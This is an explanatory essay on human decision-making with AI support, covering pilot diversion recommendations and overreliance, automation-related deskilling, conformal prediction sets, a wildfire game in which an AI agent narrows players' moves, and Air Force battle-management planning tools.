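Checking can also be slow and dull. Rieth (2023) describes a system that works out the order in which arriving aircraft should approach an airport. Air traffic controllers who use it spend a lot of time checking the computed sequence and then carry it out more or less passively. Creating order out of the traffic was the part of the job that attracted them. The people who introduced the system had not considered this.

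### Four versions of a diversion assistant

A *diversion* is a flight that lands somewhere other than its planned destination. The pilots choose the new airport, and they currently have to gather the facts from several tools. Zhang and colleagues built an assistant that puts those facts on one tablet and tested it with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. The pilots had a median of 2,500 flight hours, and all but two were first officers. Each flew alone in a simulated Airbus A320.

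The tablet listed nearby airports with their runways, weather, flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival. Eight pilots used each version:

| Version | During normal flight | After an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not available | Plain table |
| Recommendations | Not available | Table in order of score, with up to three airports recommended and problems in yellow or red |
| Continuous hints | Table with problems in yellow or red | Same table, with highlights adjusted to the emergency |
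| Both | Table with problems in yellow or red | Same as the recommendations version |

The recommendations came from a formula that the researchers tuned by hand. In symbols, the score of airport *a* is

score(*a*) = *w*₁*g*₁(*x*₁) + *w*₂*g*₂(*x*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the airport's value on criterion *i*, such as remaining fuel, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that criterion. The function *g*ᵢ turns the value into a subscore, subtracting more for missing a requirement than it adds for exceeding one. Pilots could edit the requirements, but the score leaves out any factor that isn't in the sum, whatever the weights. The researchers told the pilots that the system used only the information in the table.

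Every pilot faced the same three emergencies in the same order. In the first, an engine failed as the aircraft climbed out of Geneva. The system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there. It was a sound choice that the researchers included to build trust.

In the second case, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The system recommended Casablanca. Four other pilots had told the researchers they would rather fly to Faro or return to Tenerife, so the researchers expected resistance. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had only the plain table, because it was about ten minutes closer. Neither case provides much evidence about overreliance, since pilots without AI agreed with the recommendation anyway.

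In the third emergency, which a pilot had experienced in real life, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system ranked Hanover first, as it is the usual alternative and has good ground connections to Hamburg. In the real event, so many flights diverted to Hanover that it filled up, but the system had no traffic data. Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic at all. If a pilot mentioned traffic, the researchers said that Hanover was already running out of capacity.

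| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Risk relative to baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 1 | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 6 | 0.92 to 39.18 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 4 | 0.56 to 28.40 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 3 | 0.39 to 23.07 |

The difference between recommendations and the baseline was statistically significant in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.02), but its size is very uncertain. The interval runs from slightly less risk than the baseline to almost forty times as much. The other two versions did not differ significantly from the baseline.

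The study provides decent evidence that recommendations can stop pilots from thinking of an important factor, but only weak evidence about which alternative is better. A later paper, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025), states that the hints led to less overreliance. But a two-sided Fisher's exact test of 6 out of 8 against 4 out of 8 gives a *p*-value of about 0.6, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers designed the scenario as a trap, so six out of eight is not an estimate of how often pilots would go wrong in ordinary use.

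Two pilots in the recommendations group did think of traffic, and both had ignored the recommended airports and worked through the problem themselves. Yet all eight in the group considered some airports independently of the ranking, mostly by asking which ones the airline preferred or by looking for familiar names. As with the San Antonio flight, having alternatives in mind did not protect them. Asking the airline may have made matters worse, because the researchers' scripted answer was Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf.

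### How long the decisions took

After the engine failure, pilots with any of the AI versions decided faster on average than pilots with the plain table, by 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with hints and 119 with both. The interval for recommendations just includes zero (from 4 seconds slower to 174 seconds faster), but the other two intervals do not.

During the heart attack, pilots with both recommendations and hints were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but the interval runs from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. Pilots with the plain table were about as quick as those with only recommendations or only hints, because most pilots checked the nearest airport. When Hamburg was closed, pilots were not in a hurry, and the versions did not differ significantly.

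Surprisingly, recommendations alone were never faster than hints. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the time it takes to verify an answer that someone else has produced. During the heart attack, five of the eight pilots with hints used a plan they had prepared earlier in the flight. Six of the eight with both kinds of support used the recommendation to confirm what they already had in mind. This preparation happened before the researchers started timing, so part of the time saved came from pilots doing work earlier, when they were less busy, which is still useful in an emergency.

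Pilots can easily lose the benefit of such preparation. While they spent several minutes securing the failed engine, the aircraft moved far enough that they had to reorient themselves. In the Hamburg case, they had prepared for something urgent but needed a convenient airport instead. When their plans no longer fitted the situation, pilots tended to fall back on checking the system's suggestions.

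### Why red cells steered pilots

Half the pilots with continuous hints chose Hanover, although nothing on their screen recommended it. One cause was Berlin's wet runway, where the system marked the "medium to good" braking conditions in red. Pilots with the plain table either said briefly that these conditions were no problem or didn't mention them. Many pilots who saw the red agreed that the runway was fine but still found the colour hard to ignore. "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good," one said, explaining why Hanover had drawn their attention. Three of the eight pilots with continuous hints looked for airports without highlights.

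A red cell combines a fact with someone's earlier decision about where to set the threshold, and the pilot can't easily separate the two. The same red marks drawbacks that rule an airport out and drawbacks that hardly matter. Once pilots start scanning for rows without red, they are using the highlights to rank the airports, and Hanover appears to have no drawbacks because information about traffic is missing.

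This supports the suspicion that GridOptions could steer its users without recommending a plan. Its table also marks high line loadings in yellow and red, though those colours at least correspond to operating limits that matter every day. Designers of evaluative AI also have to decide what counts as evidence against an option and how prominently to show it.

Pilots were much less suspicious of highlights than of recommendations. All of them accepted the highlights, and one called them "less patronizing". Seventeen wanted recommendations, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. People may be less wary of influence when they still feel in charge. Thirty of the 32 said that the main benefit was a quick overview of the facts, which even the plain table provided. In the Hamburg case, pilots also made the fewest overreliant decisions with that table, but they decided more slowly with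 it after the engine failure.

Some pilots suggested hiding the recommendation until they had made their own decision. One compared this with how captains learn to work with a first officer. A captain who names a preferred airport will probably hear agreement, so it is better to let the first officer speak first.

### Repeated use and language models

The diversion study lasted ninety minutes per pilot, but reliance can change over a longer period. Zhang and Reicherts report that in another experiment, overreliance on recommendations increased with repeated use. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the increase occurred even when participants had only short sessions spread over time. They also found that people often judged recommendations well in easy decisions but relied on them too much in hard ones, where they had little idea of the answer.

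Language models can also both help and interfere. Zhang and Reicherts describe a study in which people chose investment funds for a given investor. One assistant recommended funds with short explanations. The other asked participants to write down their own plan and reasons, then added feedback to what they had written. With the second assistant, participants made fewer trades and diversified slightly better. The first gave them fresher ideas, and participants were evenly split on which they preferred. When an assistant asks for a plan first, its help is partly limited by what the person thought of. The study measured the quality of portfolios and people's opinions of the tools, but did not measure what participants could do later on their own.

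### What airline pilots can still do by themselves

The experiments on routes and diversions all measured how pilots decided with a tool available. The evidence on unaided skill comes from studies of a different kind of system, the automation that flies the aircraft.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots who had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours. The pilots flew in a simulator with and without three systems: the autopilot, which moves the controls; the flight director, which shows the pilot which control movements to make; and the flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft along it and directs it to each new point. They wanted to know whether the findings of a 1971 experiment still applied. In that experiment, pilots who had not flown for four months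 kept their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to visualise the aircraft's position had deteriorated.

Hand-eye skill had again held up well. Only two of the sixteen pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. When all sixteen had to fly an arrival that way, they left the course once and missed 5 of 48 altitude assignments, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. Neither the level of automation nor recent practice was significantly associated with their accuracy during the arrival.

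The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, which Casner described in Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work". None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight management computer. Fifteen still remembered how to tune a beacon and fly to it, but seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must decide to land or climb away, and six failed to fly the correct heading after climbing away. Three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

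The researchers also introduced instrument faults and disabled the warnings that would normally identify them. When the altimeter began to lag, all sixteen pilots noticed that something was wrong, but only eleven compared it with the other altimeters. Twelve strayed from their assigned altitude.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (*r* = 0.56, or about 30 per cent of the variation). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing. The correlation fits that idea, but it would also appear if weaker navigators had always paid less attention.

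Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no earlier scores, so the evidence for deskilling comes from the pilots' histories. All sixteen reported considerable early training in beacon navigation, and most could no longer do it reliably.

Researchers at Iowa State University measured the same people before and after, on a task closer to decision support. They first interviewed six pilots, three of them flight instructors, about planning a flight. From the interviews, they identified calculation and estimation as the skills most likely to fade without practice. Estimation matters even to someone who always uses a computer, because a rough estimate helps them notice a wrong answer.

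The researchers then taught students without flying experience to calculate headings, speeds, distances and fuel on an E6-B, a circular slide rule for pilots. Students had to answer every practice question correctly before the experiment began. They came back for five sessions, two weeks apart. Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last sessions, but the groups used different tools in the three between. Of the 59 students who started, 46 finished:

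| Tool in sessions 2 to 4 | Students | Correct in first session | Correct in last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule | 18 | 70% | 50% |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% |
| Automated calculator | 16 | 77% | 37% |

The calculator group's score fell by 40 points and the slide-rule group's by 20, a significant difference (*p* = 0.045). Only the calculator group reported a higher workload in the last session than in the first.

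The result is less clear than those falls suggest. The slide-rule group started lower, and the gap of 13 points in the last session is small enough to be chance. Students received no feedback after their sessions, and even those who used the slide rule every fortnight ended below their first score. Most importantly, no group went eight weeks without any sessions, so the calculator may have done no harm beyond taking the place of practice. That would still matter to an airline deciding how its staff should keep a skill, because time spent with the calculator would not help them keep it.

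### From systems that act to systems that offer

A flight management computer carries out a route, and an automated calculator returns one answer. People don't choose between options when using either tool, so the effects of these tools may not carry over to systems that offer options.

The *lumberjack effect* is one reason to expect milder effects from systems that offer options. Textor (2020) describes it as the tendency for people to gain more from extensive automation while it works and to suffer more when it fails. Someone who chooses among options has handed over less of the task than someone who watches a machine act, and so should cope better with a failure. Researchers dispute how strongly the effect applies to trained professionals in realistic conditions. The effect also concerns what happens when automation fails, which may differ from how years of use affect a skill.

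In Aviation Today's *How Increasing Levels of Automation Impact Air Traffic Controllers* (2022), Rieth says that people are more likely to feel less autonomous and competent once automation goes from providing information to making decisions. A table of airports provides information, a computed landing sequence is a decision, and suggested routes are somewhere between the two. But the pilots who trusted the red cells felt in control, and people's sense of their own competence is an imperfect guide to their skill.

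We can better judge whether the findings carry over by asking which mental work a person stops doing. Casner's pilots no longer had to track the aircraft's position, and they made most of their errors in that task. Pilots who start from a computed route no longer have to build one leg by leg. If they work that way for years, the obvious risk is that they become worse at building routes.

The flight-planning experiment suggests that dispatchers could also lose some skill in evaluating routes. Pilots who sketched their own routes noticed the danger near the storm because they were choosing the next leg. Pilots who received a complete route still evaluated it, but many only compared its total time and fuel and glanced at the national map. Dispatchers who choose among computed routes could therefore get plenty of practice at comparing totals and very little at examining where each route passes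 a storm. In this experiment, the quality of practice in evaluation depended on having built the route, which weakens the hopeful assumption that people practise evaluation whenever they choose from a table of options.

Pilots' skill at choosing a diversion airport probably depends more on ordinary flights than on emergencies. The 32 pilots had carried out a median of 1.5 diversions in their careers, far too few to keep a skill fresh, but on ordinary flights pilots regularly consider where they would land if something went wrong. A system that appears only in an emergency would not change this habit. Continuous hints would affect it every day, and could either make pilots think about nearby airports more carefully or teach them to glance down the table for a row without red. Recommendations led to the most overreliance in the Hamburg scenario, but over a career they might affect unaided skill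 less than continuous hints.

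## A wildfire game in which AI limits the choices a player may make

The pilots who saw Hanover at the top of the table could still fly to Berlin. In some newer systems, a program computes a set of options and the person has to choose one of them. Advice helps only people who can tell when to follow it, and experienced pilots in the San Antonio and Hamburg scenarios sometimes couldn't. When people can't choose anything outside the set, good results depend instead on which options it contains and how well people choose among them.

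Researchers first tried forced choice on one-off judgements, such as naming the object in a distorted photograph. In October 2025, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* extended it to a game in which players fight a forest fire move by move.

### Building a set with a chosen error rate

A classifier is a program that assigns an item to one of several categories, or labels. For a photograph, it might give "dog" 0.45, "cat" 0.35, "bear" 0.15 and "bird" 0.05. These numbers are often unreliable as probabilities. A *prediction set* is a list of labels that probably includes the right one. *Conformal prediction* is a way to build such sets so that they miss the right label no more often than the designer allows, however unreliable the classifier's numbers are.

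The designer first picks an acceptable error rate, α, and then follows four steps:

1. Gather calibration data, which are *m* photographs with known labels that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Give each photograph a score, equal to 1 minus the number the classifier assigned to the right label. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (*m* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
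4. For a new photograph, score every possible label in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold.

Suppose α is 0.2 and the nine calibration photographs have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70, and a label stays in the set if the classifier gives it at least 0.30. For the photograph above, the set is "dog" and "cat". If the classifier gave "dog" 0.95, the set would contain only "dog", so a larger set indicates more doubt.

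The method comes with a *coverage guarantee*. If *Y* is the right label and *C*(*X*) is the set for photograph *X*, then

1 − α ≤ P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*m* + 1)

The upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. The proof uses the ranks of the scores. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the score of its correct label is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. Eight of those ranks are at or below the threshold, so the set contains the correct label 80 per cent of the time. The argument fails if the new photographs differ systematically from the old ones, for instance because someone has changed the camera.

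The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose two-thirds of the photographs are clear and one-third are blurred. Sets that include the right label for 95 per cent of the clear ones and 50 per cent of the blurred ones still reach 80 per cent overall. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that applied researchers sometimes misread such a figure as a statement about an individual case.

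### Forced choice against free choice

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed making people choose from such sets. Their chance of success is then a product:

P(right answer) = P(the set contains it) × P(the person picks it when it is there)

Lowering α raises the first factor but makes the sets larger, which usually lowers the second. With *m* calibration photographs, only *m* thresholds are possible, so a designer can compare them all and keep the one with the highest product.

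That requires an estimate of the second factor, which Straitouri and colleagues derived from the mistakes people make without help. If someone shown a dog calls it a dog 60 per cent of the time and a cat 20 per cent of the time, the model predicts that, with only those two choices, they will be right in 60/(60 + 20), or 75 per cent, of cases. In simulations based on real people's unaided answers, forced choice cut errors by about 80 per cent compared with people alone, and by over 72 per cent compared with the classifier alone. Nobody had yet used the system, so these figures depend on the model of how people choose.

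Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) ran the live test in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collecting 194,407 answers from 2,751 online participants about 1,200 distorted photographs in sixteen categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. People working alone were right 76.0 per cent of the time, and the classifier 84.8 per cent. In the strict version of the system, participants could choose only from the set of labels it offered, while in the lenient version they could also click "Other" and give any label.

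Participants were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive value of α. With the lenient version, they sometimes supplied a right answer that the set had left out, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. That comparison slightly overstates the harm of allowing answers from outside the set, because some of the wrong answers came from inside it, and people make those errors with the strict version too. The difference in accuracy doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that people, like the pilots, are poor at sensing when the computer has missed something.

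People can also benefit from sets of options that they are free to ignore. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 450 participants and three tasks: naming objects in photographs, identifying emotions in Reddit comments and classifying names in Wikipedia sentences. One group had no help. Another always saw the classifier's top three labels, and a third saw conformal sets, which included the right label about as often but were smaller on average. In all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than people who saw the top three labels (*p* = 0.02 or less) and people who had no help.

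But people with conformal sets beat the classifier alone only with the photographs. With the Reddit comments they were right 59.1 per cent of the time, against 67.2 per cent for the classifier, so an organisation interested only in accuracy would have done better to use the classifier alone. Together, the two studies favour forced choice where accuracy is the only goal, although the direct comparison covers only one task and participants with no special expertise.

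### The wildfire game

Decisions about a fire are harder than identifying what a photograph shows, because each decision changes the situation for the next one, whereas an answer about a photograph doesn't change the photograph.

The game takes place on a ten-by-ten map whose tiles are healthy, burning or burnt. At each step the player clicks on one burning tile to put it out, and it becomes burnt. Burning tiles can set fire to their healthy neighbours, and they burn out after three steps if the player doesn't put them out first. Tiles with more trees catch fire more easily. If each burning neighbour has a probability *p* of igniting a tile, then *n* burning neighbours ignite it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.5 and two burning neighbours, that is 75 per cent. The game ends when nothing is burning.

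The reward at each step is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so a total of −30 means that the fire spread to about 30 tiles. The best possible total is zero. The researchers discount later losses by 1 per cent per step, which makes little difference.

The agent behind the system is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each possible action. The researchers trained it on 150,000 simulated games to play alone, with no person involved. In each situation, the system rescales the agent's estimates so that the best action has a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. The set then contains the best action and every other action *a* for which

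score(*a*) + *W* ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε (epsilon) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses, and *W* is a small random boost. Suppose four tiles are burning. Ignoring the boost, the rule works like this:

| Burning tile | Scaled score | ε = 0.10 (cut-off 0.90) | ε = 0.20 (cut-off 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | Allowed | Allowed |
| B | 0.95 | Allowed | Allowed |
| C | 0.85 | Blocked | Allowed |
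| D | 0 | Blocked | Blocked |

When ε = 0, the player can click only on tile A, so the agent is effectively playing. When ε = 1, the player can choose any burning tile. Blocked tiles appear faded on the screen.

The boost prevents sudden jumps as ε changes. Without it, tile C would be blocked at ε = 0.149 and allowed at 0.150. In the study, *W* was usually below 0.01 and rarely above 0.02. At ε = 0.14, tile C misses the cut-off by 0.01, so the boost allows it about one time in three. That chance rises gradually to 100% as ε approaches 0.15.

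Unlike α, ε does not guarantee that the set contains the best move a fixed share of the time, such as 90 per cent. That guarantee would require calibration on situations with known best moves, and nobody has a list of these. The designer has to choose ε by seeing how well people play with different values.

### Searching for the best epsilon

Trying every value of ε on enough players would be expensive, so the researchers treat the search as a *bandit problem*. In this kind of problem, a gambler facing a row of slot machines has to find the one that pays best without wasting too many coins. Here, each value of ε is a machine, each complete game is a coin, and the total reward is the payout.

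Because of the random boost, nearby values of ε produce similar sets and therefore similar average results. If *v*(ε) is the average total reward, then for some constant *L*

|*v*(ε) − *v*(ε′)| ≤ *L* × |ε − ε′|

A poor result at one value is therefore evidence against its neighbours too. The algorithm starts with two intervals, from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, and has people play several games at the midpoint of each. It drops any interval whose average is too far below the best one, cuts the others in half and repeats with more games per midpoint. With the study's settings, it uses 4 games per midpoint in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third. The tolerance shrinks as the evidence improves, so an interval has to be 38.5 tiles worse than the best to be dropped in the first round, but only about 2.4 tiles worse in the fifth. When the allotted games run out, the algorithm returns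 the midpoint with the best average.

*Narrowing Action Choices* proves that the shortfall from the best ε shrinks as the budget grows, but this guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. With the study's settings, the formula for *L* gives about 1.6 million times the largest possible loss in a single step, which is so large that the algorithm would never drop an interval. The researchers used 150 instead. Their search worked because results changed far more smoothly with ε than the theory guarantees. In a test on results from games people had already played, it came closer to the best ε than a method that spread the same budget evenly over 100 values.

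### What the players achieved

The researchers recruited 1,600 people online, gave them a short tutorial and had each play ten games, 16,000 in all. Participants played with several values of ε over their ten games, and those in the top 10 per cent earned double pay.

The best results came with ε between 0.08 and 0.12. The average reward was then 29.65 per cent better than when people played alone (ε = 1) and 2.31 per cent better than when the agent played alone. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* = 0.01).

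Because the reward counts losses, the first figure means that the fire burned about 30 per cent fewer tiles, not that 30 per cent more forest was saved. The two percentages imply that for every 100 tiles people lost on their own, the agent lost about 72, and people choosing from its sets lost about 70. The agent accounts for 28 of the 30 tiles saved, and the players' choices for fewer than two. Even the players' contribution may be slightly overstated, since the researchers picked the best-scoring range of ε and measured its advantage on the same games.

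### How people improve on an agent that beats them

In symbols, complementarity means that

*v*(together) > max(*v*(person alone), *v*(agent alone))

A system with an adjustable ε can hardly do worse on average than the agent or the person alone, because one end of the scale gives control to the agent and the other gives it to the person. The system does better than both only if some value in between outperforms the two ends.

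Suppose the player alone finds the best tile 40 per cent of the time and the agent alone 60 per cent. The agent's top two tiles include the best one 90 per cent of the time. If the system shows only those two, and the player picks the best tile in 75 per cent of the cases where it is present, the pair succeeds in 0.90 × 0.75, or 67.5 per cent, of situations. If the player chose between the two at random, the pair would succeed in only 45 per cent, which is worse than the agent alone. When the best tile is in the top two, the agent ranks it first in 60/90, or about 67 per cent, of cases, so the player must beat that rate for the pair to outperform the agent. A player who is weaker overall may still do this, because the system spares people the search through many tiles, where they are weakest, and leaves them a comparison that they may make better than the agent.

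The usual explanation for such an advantage is that people have private information. Hullman and colleagues argue that full automation should give the best decisions when a person has no information that the model lacks and the model uses its data efficiently. People become useful when they know something extra, as the waterworks operator did about the grinding pump. But the wildfire agent receives the state of the game, so the players had no private information to contribute.

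A more likely explanation is that the agent and the players make different mistakes. The network's estimates are approximate, so when two tiles score 1.00 and 0.95, their order may be mostly due to error. A person who notices that one fire is heading for a dense corner can use that to choose between them, even if the network's estimates don't reflect it. Cresswell and colleagues found something similar with their photographs. The classifier's accuracy varied much more between categories than people's did, and in some categories people given its sets were more accurate than both the classifier and people without help. In the categories where the classifier did badly, such as bandages and buckets, its sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help.

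*Narrowing Action Choices* does not test which explanation is right and leaves the causes of complementarity to further work. If the cause is that the player and the agent make different mistakes, the benefit may not last. A better-trained agent would misrank fewer actions of nearly equal value, and a player could not improve on a perfect agent.

### When the set leaves out the right answer

A participant who would have recognised a bear will answer wrongly if the system offers only "dog" and "cat". *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this *counterfactual harm*, meaning that a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Average accuracy doesn't show how often this happens. If people get 76 answers in 100 right alone and 85 with the system, the system might have corrected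 twelve answers and made three others wrong, which leaves three people worse off if each answer decides something for a different person.

This harm depends on how the same participant would answer the same question with and without the system. Straitouri and colleagues can measure it without observing both answers because they assume that removing wrong labels never turns someone's right answer into a wrong one. Harm then occurs exactly when the unaided person is right and the set omits that answer. Designers can count such cases from people's unaided answers, before anyone uses the system.

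They can also cap the harm. Suppose that out of *n* unaided answers, a given filter would have spoiled *k*. The designer accepts the filter only if

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ the cap

With 199 answers and a cap of 5 per cent, a filter may spoil at most nine answers, because (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05. The extra 1 allows for the next, unseen case. As with coverage, the guarantee applies only to the average, so the rate of harm could be higher in one group of people.

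The researchers tried this with five classifiers on the distorted photographs. Every filter that restricted people's choices caused some harm. The most accurate filters exceeded a 1 per cent cap on harm, so a designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up to reduce the harm. The method also relies on an assumption that can't be checked directly. A weaker assumption, which experiments can test, gives only upper and lower limits on the harm, and these are often far apart.

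Better sets might ease the conflict. A conformal set always adds labels in the order the classifier ranks them, even if people often confuse the top two. The algorithm in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) builds its set step by step and compares more combinations, including the conformal set, so by its own estimate the set it chooses is never less successful than the conformal set.

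Nobody has measured this kind of harm in the wildfire game, where a player would lose more forest because the system blocked a better move. The results are somewhat reassuring, because the average loss fell with the system and heavy losses also became rarer. But this comparison is between groups of games, so it cannot show whether a particular player would have done better on a particular map without the restriction.

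Straitouri and colleagues (2022) add that experts should still be able to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances. This safeguard helps only if the experts recognise those circumstances and can still do the work themselves.

### Whether a toy game can guide real decisions

The researchers acknowledge that they tested one simplified game. Its players were members of the public with a few minutes of training, so their unaided results are weak evidence of how firefighters would perform. Experts would probably gain less from having their worst moves blocked, but they might choose better from the moves still allowed, and the study can't show which effect would be larger. The game also has a precise reward, a fixed list of possible moves and unlimited restarts, whereas a fire service can't repeat a real fire several hundred times to find the best ε.

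A fire service could do much of the search for a good value of ε in simulation. Before the main study, 30 volunteers played 200 games without help. For each starting map, the researchers found a simple computer strategy that scored about as well as the volunteers, then had these simulated players use the system. The simulations suggested values of ε between 0 and 0.3, and the best range for real players fell inside that. A fire service would still need a realistic simulator and a trial with its own staff, but not thousands of real fires. The evidence for forced choice in general also includes the photograph study.

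### Whether a coverage guarantee is any use to the chooser

Hullman and colleagues raise a different kind of objection. A prediction set does not show which of its members are more likely, so someone who wants the best average result has no well-defined way to use it.

Suppose a set for tonight's wind contains "north" and "east", and a fire commander has to place a crew. On the ridge, the crew would lose 10 hectares in a north wind and 40 in an east wind. On the road, it would lose 20 either way. If a north wind is 80 per cent likely, the ridge is better, with an average loss of 16 hectares. If both winds are equally likely, the road is better, because the average loss on the ridge rises to 25. The commander can't tell from the set how likely each wind is, even knowing that such sets include the actual wind direction 95 per cent of the time.

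A more cautious commander can use the set as it is. The worst loss is 40 hectares on the ridge and 20 on the road, so the commander sends the crew to the road. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that choosing the action with the smallest worst loss is best for someone who wants to limit the worst case and knows only the set and its coverage. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) develops a similar justification for decisions in which the outcome depends on the action taken, as it usually does in firefighting.

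Sets may also help people whose attention is limited, because they can look properly at five possible labels but would probably skip most of a thousand. Hullman and colleagues list this as one plausible way of using a set. People also seem to respond sensibly to the stated coverage. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants whose conformal sets contained the right answer 94 per cent of the time chose from them 95 per cent of the time, though they were free to choose other answers.

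The objection is weakest against the wildfire system, because its designers make no claim about coverage and players only have to pick a tile. The designers justify ε by the results people achieve. Hullman and colleagues are also wary of this approach, because a value that someone tuned without understanding why it works may fail when the task or the people change slightly.

### What happens when the limits are lifted

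All these results describe aided performance. None of the studies tested whether practising with restricted choices made people better or worse at choosing freely later. In the wildfire study, "people alone" means games with ε = 1, which participants played mixed in with restricted ones. Those games provide a baseline for the system, but the paper does not compare performance in them before and after practice.

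There are reasons to expect players to learn. The screen fades the burning tiles that the agent rates as poor and leaves the good ones available. A beginner who sees dozens of such sets might work out that tiles next to dense forest usually stay available while isolated ones fade. The player also makes every move and sees at once how it affects the fire. Because the system blocks the worst moves, games aren't lost early, so beginners can practise situations they would seldom reach alone.

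The faded tiles may also limit learning or erode skill, because the system never explains why it has blocked a tile and players can't try a blocked move to find out what is wrong with it. That deprives them of some of the feedback that Bainbridge considered essential to skill. Feedback on the allowed moves may be weak too. If those moves are almost equally good, as the agent estimates, the result will barely depend on which one the player picks, and the random spread of the fire will hide most of the difference. When only one tile is allowed, the player gets no practice in choosing.

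The skill most likely to suffer is searching the whole map for promising moves, because the agent does that part. Players might get better at comparing two or three good moves. The novices in this study risk never learning to search the map themselves (never-skilling), while an experienced fire commander would risk losing that ability (deskilling).

The way the designers choose ε adds to the risk. The algorithm searches for the value that gives the best result in the current game, and what the player learns is not part of that measure. A less restrictive set of choices might lose a few more tiles now and produce a better player later, but the search would not select it. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to generate tips that people can ignore, so they can still try a bad move and learn from it.

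An experiment could settle much of this at modest cost, since the whole wildfire study cost £5,280. Researchers could randomly assign beginners to several sessions with ε at 0.10 or at 1, then have everyone play the same new maps without restrictions, once immediately and once a few weeks later. The published data might allow a first look without new players, because participants played under several values of ε. If the records preserve the order of the games, anyone could check whether people played their unrestricted games better or worse after more restricted ones. Ten games in about twenty minutes would reveal only short-term effects, but there is no other evidence yet on how these restrictions affect players' own skill.

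## Military planners who receive machine-made courses of action

The wildfire system leaves a player only a few tiles to choose from, whereas planning software that the US Air Force has been testing since 2025 can produce thousands of plans in an hour, which someone then has to narrow down. The tests are called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each, developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools, while battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, try them in simulated combat. The battle managers also plan without the tools for comparison.

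### What a course of action contains

A course of action sets out who will do what, when, where and with what support. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force release, says the purpose of a course of action is to map a sequence of actions that fits the commander's intent, the commander's statement of what the operation should achieve. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind DASH, gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions. Each approach has its own risks and needs its own support, such as tankers for refuelling, surveillance aircraft and attacks on enemy air defences.

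US joint doctrine sets out how a staff should write and compare such plans. After analysing the mission, planners develop a few courses of action. Each must be adequate (it would accomplish the mission), feasible with the time and forces available, acceptable in its cost and risk, distinguishable from the others, and complete. The staff then wargames each plan, playing it through against the enemy's likely responses, before comparing the plans on agreed criteria and recommending one. Commanders were therefore receiving finished recommendations long before computers wrote any. The process can take weeks for a large operation, far longer than the minutes the DASH crews had.

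Staffs write only a few plans because finding and combining the parts of each one is slow. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, explains that a complicated task may need two aircraft carrying different weapons, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link.

The number of possible plans also multiplies with each choice. Four routes, three mixes of aircraft, five tanker positions and six departure times make 360 combinations for a single target, and the choice of weapons adds more. A program can check them all, discard those in which an aircraft runs out of fuel or arrives before its escort, and score the rest. According to Henley, tools in the third DASH round accounted for risk, fuel, time limits, the mix of aircraft and routes, and produced plans in under a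 minute.

### From decision trees to software agents

*Stop Saying "AI"* explains the role of military decision-support software through the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making. The software mainly helps staffs observe and orient by turning raw intelligence into a coherent picture, and its ranked courses of action help them decide. Developers increasingly train these programs on data, for example to recognise tanks in sensor images, instead of writing decision trees by hand. Vendors also advertise language models that draft briefings.

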